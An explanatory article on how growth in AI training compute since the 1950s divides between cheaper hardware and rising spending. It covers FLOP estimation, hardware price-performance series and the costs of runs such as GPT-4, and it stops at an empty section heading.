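# Cheaper hardware and rising investment as sources of growth in AI training compute since the 1940s

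## Training compute and how its growth is divided

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fit a trend that starts near 3 × 10⁴ operations in 1952. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), which is about twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Such growth has two possible sources. Hardware gets cheaper, so each dollar buys more operations, and developers spend more on each model.

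### What a training run is

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are essentially large sets of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A training run sets these numbers. The computer passes an example, such as an image or a stretch of text, through the network, compares the output with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for the whole dataset, sometimes many times. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) places training between the design of a model and later enhancements such as fine-tuning, which usually need much less compute. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but models produce so many answers that inference used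 most AI compute by 2024.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, an amount called a petaflop/s-day in older papers.

Developers often don't publish how much compute a training run used, but outsiders can estimate it in two ways. One is to count operations. Passing an example forward through a simple network takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. A run therefore needs roughly 6 FLOP × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. The other is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilization,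 which is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilization is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, according to *Estimation*, a methods page by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the largest public database of training compute estimates.

*AI and Compute* (2018), an analysis by OpenAI, applies both methods to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's developers trained it with 90 passes over 1.2 million images, at about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, and from this OpenAI estimated a total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The developers used two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, for five to six days. At an assumed utilization of 33%, the hardware method gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two estimates are close, but OpenAI warns that the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of two.

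In its counts of training compute, Epoch AI weights 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, although 16-bit operations are less demanding, and for some old systems it counts operations on whole numbers. Nearly all published figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that papers rarely report the earlier trial runs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a model's whole development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Leaving out the rest doesn't affect growth rates if this ratio stays constant, but for most of the record there is too little information to check.

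Compute became the usual measure of scale largely because it is easy to measure. OpenAI named three inputs to AI progress (algorithms, data and compute) and called only compute "unusually quantifiable". It measured compute per model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data center, because it thought this was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Research on scaling laws gave better support for the choice by showing that, across several kinds of model, error on the training task falls smoothly as compute rises, following a power law. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also used the measure, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

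Training compute is an imperfect proxy for progress in AI, because some important results have used only modest amounts of it. OpenAI's list of such results includes the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That model took about 1/900 of the compute that OpenAI estimated for Google's 2016 translation system.

### The identity and the log shares

Training compute is a product of two quantities:

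training compute (FLOP) = training spending ($) × price-performance (FLOP per $)

Training spending here means the money spent on computation for the run, excluding salaries. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write the same relation as a function that converts an investment in dollars into a number of operations.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that Nvidia's H100 costs about $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, or 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar of the purchase price. A developer who links thousands of these chips gets less compute per dollar, because the cluster also needs networking, cooling and power, and because no training run reaches peak speed. The identity holds exactly only if price-performance is the run's total FLOP divided by its total cost. Price-performance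 figures based on chip prices approximate that ratio.

Since compute is a product, the growth factors multiply. Take an invented case in which compute grows 100-fold over some period while price-performance grows 4-fold and spending 25-fold. To say how much of the hundredfold each one supplied, one needs a scale on which the parts add up to the whole, and logarithms provide it:

log 100 = log 4 + log 25, or in numbers 2 = 0.60 + 1.40

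Cheaper hardware accounts for 0.60 of the 2 orders of magnitude (about 30%), and spending accounts for the other 70%. These percentages are log shares, where a factor's log share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of total growth.

When price-performance grows 4-fold and spending 25-fold, their log shares of compute growth are 30% and 70%, and these shares stay the same however long the two trends continue. Dividing 25 by 4 would instead suggest that spending mattered about six times as much, but that ratio depends on the length of the period. Over twice the time, price-performance would grow 16-fold and spending 625-fold, a ratio of 39. Over half the time, the factors would be 2 and 5, a ratio of 2.5. Subtraction doesn't fully divide the growth between the two sources either. Compute rises by 99 units from a start of 1, of which cheaper hardware alone would have added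 3 and higher spending alone 24. The remaining 72 arise only when both change together.

Epoch AI applies the log-share formula to recent growth in training compute, dividing it among the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. This split shows how the choice of period can matter with real data, where trends are less tidy than in the invented case. Chip speed grew 1.4-fold a year if measured from 2018 and 1.6-fold a year if measured from 2017. The split does not separate cheaper hardware from rising investment, because a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price leaves FLOP per dollar unchanged.

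### Yearly factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Researchers express growth as a yearly factor, in orders of magnitude per year, or as a doubling time, and these measures are interchangeable. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months.

| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
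|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 0.15 | 24 months | 32-fold |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months | about 1,000-fold |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 9.5 months | about 6,300-fold |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6 months | about 1 million-fold |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10 billion-fold |

The first row is the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Rounding a growth rate causes large errors over long periods. Sevilla and colleagues list the growth in training compute from 1952 to 2010 as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, with a doubling time of 21.3 months. But a rate of exactly 0.2 would mean doubling every 18 months, and a doubling time of 21.3 months corresponds to a rate of 0.17. Over 58 years, the total growth implied by these two rates differs by a factor of about 60.

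The log share of cheaper hardware also equals the doubling time of compute divided by the doubling time of price-performance. If the hypothetical hundredfold growth took four years, compute doubled every 7.2 months and price-performance every 24 months, so the share is again 7.2 / 24, or 30%.

### Which prices, which dollars

The number of operations in a training run is a physical count, so it does not depend on the choice of prices, but the division of its growth between cheaper hardware and rising investment does.

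Inflation is the simplest case. If general prices rose by 25% over the period of the invented example, spending that grew 25-fold in current dollars grew only 20-fold in constant dollars, while FLOP per constant dollar grew 5-fold instead of 4-fold. The product is still 100, but the share of growth due to cheaper hardware rises from 30% to 35%. Either calculation is valid if both factors use the same kind of dollars.

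A less obvious choice is how much of the hardware's cost to assign to a training run. Cottier and colleagues amortize, counting only the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, so a longer run costs more. A study could instead count the full purchase price of the cluster. A longer run then gets more operations per dollar, which looks like better price-performance even though the hardware is no cheaper. This matters because training runs for leading models have been growing longer by about 1.4 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year, against 2.4-fold for the training costs of Cottier and colleagues, and attributes the gap to longer runs and staff pay. Of these, only longer runs can explain the gap, because the 2.4-fold trend covers hardware and energy but not salaries.

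Price measures that differ by a constant ratio give the same shares of growth, because the shares depend only on growth rates. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs about twice as high using cloud rental rates as using amortized hardware, but the two estimates grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year for cloud rental and 2.4 for amortized hardware.

Some price series are unsuitable for estimating spending. If spending in the invented example were unknown, a researcher might divide the 100-fold growth in compute by a 4-fold gain in price-performance at 32-bit precision and infer that spending rose 25-fold. But if developers had meanwhile moved to 16-bit arithmetic and gained a further 2.5-fold from it, their FLOP per dollar and their spending would each have risen 10-fold, and each would account for 50% of the growth in compute.

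### What the record can cover

Computer prices go back to the 1940s, when the first electronic machines appeared, but the earliest trained system in Our World in Data's chart is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950 and that could remember its way through a maze. Without a training run from the 1940s, growth in training compute can be divided between cheaper hardware and rising investment only from the 1950s onward.

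Data on early systems are also sparse. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from 1952 to 2010. Epoch AI's database has since grown to over 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling*, though not all have a compute figure. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3 for systems after 2012, and only to within an order of magnitude for older ones. Recent figures can be poor too because companies disclose little, and Epoch AI marks its weakest estimates as uncertain by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

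Such errors matter more over short periods. Compute grew by nearly ten orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2010, so a tenfold error at one end changes the total, measured in orders of magnitude, by about a tenth. Over a short period, the same error can dominate the result. In the invented example, the 4-fold gain in price-performance would make up 24% of the growth if compute had really grown 300-fold instead of 100-fold, and 40% if it had grown 33-fold.

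Cost data start later still, with Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* covering 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. For earlier decades, spending is mostly inferred by dividing compute by price-performance, so overstating price-performance understates spending by the same factor.

Forecasters ask how much of the growth in training compute since the 1950s came from cheaper hardware and how much from larger budgets, because the two sources have different limits. OpenAI noted in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. If most of the growth comes from cheaper hardware, it can continue while budgets stay flat. If most of it comes from spending, it slows once developers can no longer raise their budgets at the same pace, even if chips keep improving as before. Forecasts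 of AI have relied on this kind of extrapolation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, as Our World in Data describes it, asked when the computation to train a system comparable to the human brain might become affordable, which depends on both the price of computation and how much someone will be willing to pay.

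## How much cheaper computation has become since the 1940s

A chip's price-performance is usually its speed divided by its price, in FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) reports this measure for graphics processors, with prices adjusted for inflation. The identity for training compute instead uses total FLOP per dollar, which depends on how long the chip stays in use. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) assumes two years, or about 63 million seconds. On that assumption, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, which had the best price-performance for 32-bit arithmetic in Epoch's data, delivers about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which corresponds to 6.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Assuming a longer life for every chip would raise total FLOP per dollar without changing its growth rate.

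### Transistors, speed, energy and utilization

Price-performance is easy to confuse with four other quantities that have improved alongside it, at different rates.

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, and speed doesn't follow that number exactly. Epoch AI examined 47 chips that researchers used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years and speed at 32-bit precision doubled every 2.3 years, with both measured per chip, not per dollar.

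When chip prices rise, growth in speed per chip overstates the buyer's gain. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, tracked Nvidia's data-center processors from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply that speed per dollar doubled roughly every two years.

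Energy efficiency, in FLOP/s per watt, affects the electricity bill, which is only part of a training run's cost. The two studies differ on whether it has improved faster than price-performance. In Epoch AI's sample, energy efficiency doubled every 3.0 years and price-performance every 2.1 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that energy efficiency improved faster than price-performance for Nvidia's data-center chips, whose power draw doubled only about every 15 years. Epoch AI's sample also includes consumer cards and chips from other makers.

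Nearly every price-performance series uses the manufacturer's stated peak speed and ignores utilization. According to Epoch AI, training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak speed, and common supercomputing workloads only 5% to 20%. A developer who raises utilization from 30% to 45% gets 1.5 times as many operations per dollar from the same chip at the same price, but no chip price series would show this gain. Peak speeds still give the right growth rate if utilization stays constant, and AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) assumes that it roughly does. It may not, because the speed at which AI chips move data to and from memory has doubled only about every four years, which makes it harder to keep their arithmetic units busy.

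### The record since 1945

The longest price series is the work of William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he collected price and performance data on 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed in computations per second, on a scale where a person with pencil and paper scores 1. (That person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.)

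No single test works for both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several measures into one index. He used the time needed for an addition for the oldest devices, mostly a formula combining calculation time, memory, word length and input-output time for computers up to about 1975, and benchmark programs for later ones. An index linked this way could become badly inaccurate over a trillionfold increase, so he checked it against a direct test, in which a colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person by that test and 4.1 × 10¹¹ times as fast by the index.

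Nordhaus estimated the cost of owning and running each machine in constant dollars, so his series is closer to the cost of a computation than to the purchase price of a computer. He assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs.

Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. The trend then changed, most likely in 1944 according to a statistical test, though the test can't distinguish that year from the years around it. Computation has become cheaper in every decade since.

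The published growth rates are logarithmic and use different bases, so they can't be compared directly. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, so his 74% a year for 1985 to 1995 means that each year a dollar bought e^0.743, or 2.1, times as much computation as the year before. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended his approach to 2022 but used base-10 logarithms. Their 19.5% a year for 2000 to 2005 means a yearly factor of 10^0.195, or 1.57, which is the same pace as Nordhaus's 45% for 1945 to 1955. The table converts both series to ordinary yearly factors.

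| Period | Hardware | Yearly growth in computation per dollar | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.57-fold | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.53-fold | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.44-fold | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 1.24-fold | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 2.10-fold | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
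| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.84-fold | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | 1.57-fold | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 1.23-fold | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 1.03-fold | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs, 32-bit | 1.39-fold | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs, 32-bit | 1.21-fold | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |

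There is no agreed explanation for the slow progress before 1985. When Nordhaus compared the median machine of each decade instead of fitting a trend, the slowdown appeared earlier, in the 1960s and 1970s, and he did not settle when it happened or why. Progress was rapid in the decades that followed, and between 1982 and 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than expected from transistor counts (Moore's law).

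Nordhaus's rates compound to a gain of about 12.5 orders of magnitude between 1945 and 2006. This total depends heavily on the unit. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run estimates. Three count instructions or similar simple operations per second, and they show the amount a dollar buys growing tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s. The fourth, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), counts floating-point operations and shows a tenfold gain only every 7.7 years, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. At that rate, the gain over Nordhaus's 61 years would be about 8 orders of magnitude instead of 12.5.

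Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, so the slower series is the closer match. It also uses better data than the only other series in the same unit, a Wikipedia list that implies a tenfold gain every four years but has just two entries from before 1990. The gap of four to five orders of magnitude matters for the early decades of AI because researchers mostly infer spending in that period from compute and price-performance.

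The other three series have overlapping data sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. An earlier version of Nordhaus's study and a 2014 series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber both draw on figures collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different dataset, by John McCallum, but Nordhaus's 2007 study also relies on that dataset for machines up to 2003.

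Official statistics show a much slower fall. The US government's price index for computers fell by about 20% a year in real terms between 1969 and 2004, against about 50% for Nordhaus's series, both as logarithmic rates. Nordhaus thought the main reason was that people buy computers for more than computing. In late 2005, for example, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. But he estimated that excluding the other parts would raise the decline since 1965 only from 45% to 48% a year, far too little to close the gap. His other reason was that the official indexes track the prices of components, while his tracks the cost of performing a task.

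The slowdown after 2005 is easier to explain than the earlier one. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could double the number on a chip without making it hotter. Once this relation, known as Dennard scaling, no longer held, heat kept clock speeds from rising, and engineers made chips faster mainly by adding cores that work in parallel.

The near-standstill in CPU performance per dollar after 2015 is an average over four very different benchmarks. Coyle and Hampton found that whole-number throughput per dollar, which benefits from extra cores, still grew by about 12% a year. The cost of high speed on a single floating-point task rose by about 15% a year, possibly because of demand for high-performance computing and, from 2020, chip shortages. Training neural networks depends on throughput, so the average makes CPUs look worse for training than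 they were. AI developers had moved to other chips by then, so this made little difference to AI training.

### Graphics processors and the 32-bit trend

Chipmakers designed GPUs to draw images by applying the same instruction to many numbers at once. The matrix multiplications in a neural network also repeat the same operations on many numbers, and from about 2010 researchers increasingly used GPUs for machine learning.

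Early studies of GPU prices suggested that the decline in the cost of computing had slowed sharply. AI Impacts estimated in 2017 that performance per dollar on the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a tenfold improvement took 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic between 2011 and early 2020, equivalent to a doubling every five years.

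A larger study by Epoch AI in 2022 found much faster progress. Across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or rose tenfold in about eight years. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prices and models. AI Impacts preferred the prices shops charged for cards, and these rose in 2017, probably because of demand from cryptocurrency miners. With release prices, which Epoch AI used, the AI Impacts estimate for a tenfold improvement falls from 17 years to 12.5. AI Impacts also followed only the cheapest computation available at each date, while Epoch AI fitted a line through all the models. When Epoch AI kept only the card with the best price-performance in each month, its estimate for a tenfold improvement lengthened to 9.8 years.

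Among the 26 GPU models in the dataset that had been used in machine learning research, price-performance doubled faster, every 2.07 years. The confidence interval is wide (1.54 to 3.13 years), and Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate arose because laboratories had begun to buy better cards. It considered 2.5 years a more reliable figure for the hardware itself.

The chips that developers train on are rarely the cheapest per operation. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer with a 2002 list price of $50 million cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Epoch AI found in 2023 that GPUs used for machine learning had lower 32-bit price-performance than other GPUs. This is partly because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, and cheap consumer cards lack the connections for this. 32-bit speed has also become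 a poor measure of what machine learning GPUs do.

### What shorter number formats added

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The 32-bit floating-point format (FP32) is accurate to about seven significant digits. Formats with 16 or 8 bits are less accurate but need less memory and chip space, so a chip of a given size can perform more operations at once. Neural networks work well enough despite the rounding errors that developers can train and run them in these shorter formats.

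Nvidia built support for 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) into its GPUs in 2016. A year later it added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices directly. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each first-generation core could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, which took 64 multiply-and-add operations.

Epoch AI compared the peak speeds of the same chips in different formats:

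| Format | Average speed relative to FP32 | Nvidia H100 relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, tensor cores | about 8-fold | about 15-fold |
| 8-bit whole numbers, tensor cores | about 13-fold | about 30-fold |
| 4-bit whole numbers, tensor cores | about 18-fold | not given |

An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of progress in chip speed at the FP32 pace of 2.3 years per doubling. FP32 price-performance for machine learning chips grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. If a developer moved from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores over ten years, the switch would add another 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, and FLOP per dollar would double every 1.3 years instead of every 2.1.

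Shorter numbers explain only part of the eightfold gain. Halving the number of bits usually about doubles a chip's speed, so most of the gain must come from the tensor cores and from designers giving more of the chip to low-precision work. AI Impacts suggested in 2020 that the rapid improvement in 16-bit price-performance (tenfold in about 10 years for ordinary operations and 5 years for combined multiply-and-add steps) might be a catching-up effect of this kind. Each such gain is a one-time increase. Another can follow when developers go from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, but eventually they have no more bits to cut.

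Mixing number formats can also make steady progress look much faster than it is. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or double every 1.08 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this claim compares older chips' speeds at 16 bits with newer chips' speeds at as few as 4 bits, and that the resulting rate is nearly double what they measured.

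On the other hand, using FP32 throughout leaves out the gain developers got from lower-precision formats. In a later comment on *Trends in GPU price performance*, the version of Epoch AI's 2022 study on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who appears to be one of the study's authors conceded that FP32 is "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML". The choice of format can also reverse a ranking. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best price-performance at FP32, but in 4-bit arithmetic Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar.

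This also casts doubt on the GPU slowdown after 2015 in Coyle and Hampton's figures, at least part of which probably comes from measuring performance at FP32. They used Epoch AI's 2022 data, and the slowdown falls in the years when Nvidia was adding 16-bit hardware and tensor cores. They defended the choice of FP32 by citing Epoch AI's finding that FP16 price-performance had grown at about the same rate, doubling every 2.3 years. But that estimate came from only 91 GPUs and had an interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years, so 16-bit price-performance could have grown considerably faster.

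### AI chips since 2023

For the years since 2023 there is a more direct measure, because Epoch AI now has estimates of how many AI chips of each type buyers bought. In 2026 it calculated the performance per dollar of all the chips sold in each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

This weights each chip by the money spent on it, so a chip that offers excellent value but sells in small numbers has little effect on the result. The 2022 study counted each of its 470 models equally, regardless of how many units it sold.

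From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, price-performance measured this way grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years (interval 1.4 to 2.3). Without adjusting for inflation, the growth rate is 45% a year.

Price-performance rose by only about 6% a year through mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200. It then roughly doubled every year through the end of 2025, as Nvidia began to ship its Blackwell generation. Blackwell's GB200 offered about 1.75 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the H100's 2025 price, and the later GB300 offered about 2.3 times. Together these two chips accounted for 79% of tracked spending in the last quarter of 2025. On average, chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which had improved on those bought in 2023 by only 23%.

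The 12 quarters behind the 49% rate mostly record a single change of hardware generation, and the fitted rate is sensitive to this. Comparing only the first and last quarters (a rise from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² in Epoch AI's unit) gives a lower rate, about 40% a year, because the first quarter lay well above the fitted line. Epoch AI obtained its interval by repeatedly resampling the data, but the uncertainty about the longer trend is probably wider than that interval, because there are so few quarters and each is closely related to the next.

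Google's and Amazon's chips look far cheaper than Nvidia's in these data. Per dollar, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the performance of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI measures their prices differently. For Nvidia's chips, it uses what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin, which depends partly on demand. Google and Amazon design their own chips and did not sell them in the period covered, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Customers who rent these chips through Google's or Amazon's cloud service pay a further margin.

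The low price is roughly right for Google's own training runs, since it is what Google pays for another chip, excluding design costs. It is too low as an estimate of what the chips would cost anyone else. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Trainium2 would change the average only slightly, lowering performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 from 2.3 to about 2.2 times the H100's level.

The estimate also uses a single price for each chip, before adjusting for inflation, so it leaves out later discounts. The only exception is the H100 line, whose price Epoch AI lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The prices come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database and exclude servers, networks and data-center buildings. If those costs fall more slowly than the price of chip performance, FLOP per dollar for a whole training run grows more slowly than 49% a year.

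Epoch AI's series measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so a 16-bit operation counts twice as much as an 8-bit one. Switching to shorter numbers therefore doesn't count as an improvement in the chip. But training compute counts operations equally whatever their length, and *AI Chip Sales* reports that the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic over three years would have gained a further factor of two, or 26% a year. Combined with the series' 49% annual growth, peak operations per dollar would have grown by almost 90% a year. Dividing that developer's training compute by Epoch AI's series would overestimate the growth in its spending.

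### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips puts speed, price and price-performance side by side. The P100 came out in 2016, and the GB300 began to sell in volume in 2025. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, in the same bit-weighted unit, and costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold:

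200 / 5.5 ≈ 37, or in logarithms 2.30 − 0.74 ≈ 1.57

The small mismatch is due to rounding. A 37-fold gain over nine years is 49% a year, the same as the fitted rate since 2023. Two chips are a small sample, and the P100 predates tensor cores, so the comparison includes the one-time gain from adding them. Still, it suggests that the jump with Blackwell made up for the flat stretch before it and did not lift price-performance above its long-run trend.

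Measured in orders of magnitude, the increase in chip price (0.74) was 32% of the increase in speed (2.30), so buyers paid for roughly a third of the speed gain through higher chip prices. The broader trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured give a similar share. Prices doubled every 5.03 years and 16-bit speed every 1.43 years, so higher prices correspond to 28% of the growth in speed.

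## How much is spent on a training run

The other factor in training compute is spending, which is harder to measure than price-performance because developers rarely say what a model cost. In news reports and forecasts, "investment" can also mean anything from tens of millions of dollars for one training run to hundreds of billions for a year of building data centers. These sums grow at different rates, so the share of compute growth attributed to spending depends on which one is used.

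### The cost of GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, including electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. This is the figure to use in the identity for training compute.

Renting the chips used to train GPT-4 from a cloud provider would have cost around $80 million, if the usual twofold gap between the two kinds of estimate holds. OpenAI probably paid less, since large developers usually own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

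The hardware cost of GPT-4 rises to $90 million when experiments and failed attempts are included, but this excludes staff and electricity. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely, so GPT-4 probably cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop.

The cluster used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the final training run. Its owner could use the machines for other work before and after GPT-4, so most of that price isn't a cost of the model. But someone had to pay it before training could start, so it is a better guide to who can afford to compete than the cost of the run.

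| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training spending | Hardware value lost during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Cloud rental | The same chip-hours at rental prices | about $80 million |
| Development hardware | Hardware value lost during the final run and all experiments | $90 million |
| Full development cost | Development hardware, electricity and staff | $140–190 million |
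| Cluster purchase | Chips, servers and network equipment | $800 million |

Public statements about spending often don't make clear whether a figure is the cost of the training run alone or the purchase price of the cluster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean the cost of the run alone, which would have been well above their trend. If he meant the purchase price of the cluster, GPT-4's cluster had already cost nearly as much.

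### How the cost model works

Cottier and colleagues started from 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database. They kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they selected the 41 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental rates, covering 24 types of chip.

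The model first calculates what each chip cost to buy and install. It multiplies the chip's price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 to cover the network that links the servers. For Nvidia's A100, which sold for $15,000 in 2020 and has a server factor of 1.66, this gives about $30,600.

The second step is to account for depreciation. An old chip loses value when newer ones do the same work for less, so the researchers assumed that hardware loses value as fast as price-performance improves. They used the 32-bit trend of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means a loss of 28% a year. If a year passes before the training run starts, the A100 is worth about $22,200 by then.

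The third step charges the run for the value lost while it lasts:

hardware cost per chip = value at the start × (hours of training / 8,760) × 0.322

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is 0.14 converted from a base-10 to a natural logarithm. A 90-day run would use up about $1,760 of the A100's value, or 6% of the original $30,600, so buying a cluster costs much more than a single run on it. For GPT-4, the corresponding share was 5%, including electricity.

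The last step adds the cost of electricity, which depends on the chips' rated power, the fraction of it they draw in practice, the overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the industrial electricity price. On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, other server parts 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%.

Google's TPUs had no sale price, so Cottier and colleagues estimated a low value for each chip from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of an Nvidia chip with similar performance, then took the geometric mean. For the TPU v4, the estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, and the mean was $5,200. The low cost of TPUs helps explain why Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million, appears cheaper than GPT-4 although it used more than twice as much compute.

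An individual cost estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and by a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. The researchers could check only two estimates against outside evidence. The training logbook for Meta's OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at roughly $2,500 an hour, or $2.0 million, compared with an estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, the project's grant and energy use imply about $1.2 million for the final run, compared with an estimate of $0.8 million. Both estimates were too low, so other runs may also have cost more than estimated. An error that stayed proportionally the same over time would not affect the growth rate.

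Cottier and colleagues made a separate estimate of staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors named in each paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of their working time on the model and cost their employer about $330,000 a year. Staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the full development cost, or 19 to 33% if company shares are excluded from pay. Energy accounted for 2 to 6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

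The share of development cost spent on staff changed little between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's list of contributors grew from 25 to 284 people, while the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Including salaries would have made little difference to the growth rate of costs between the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Growth since 2016

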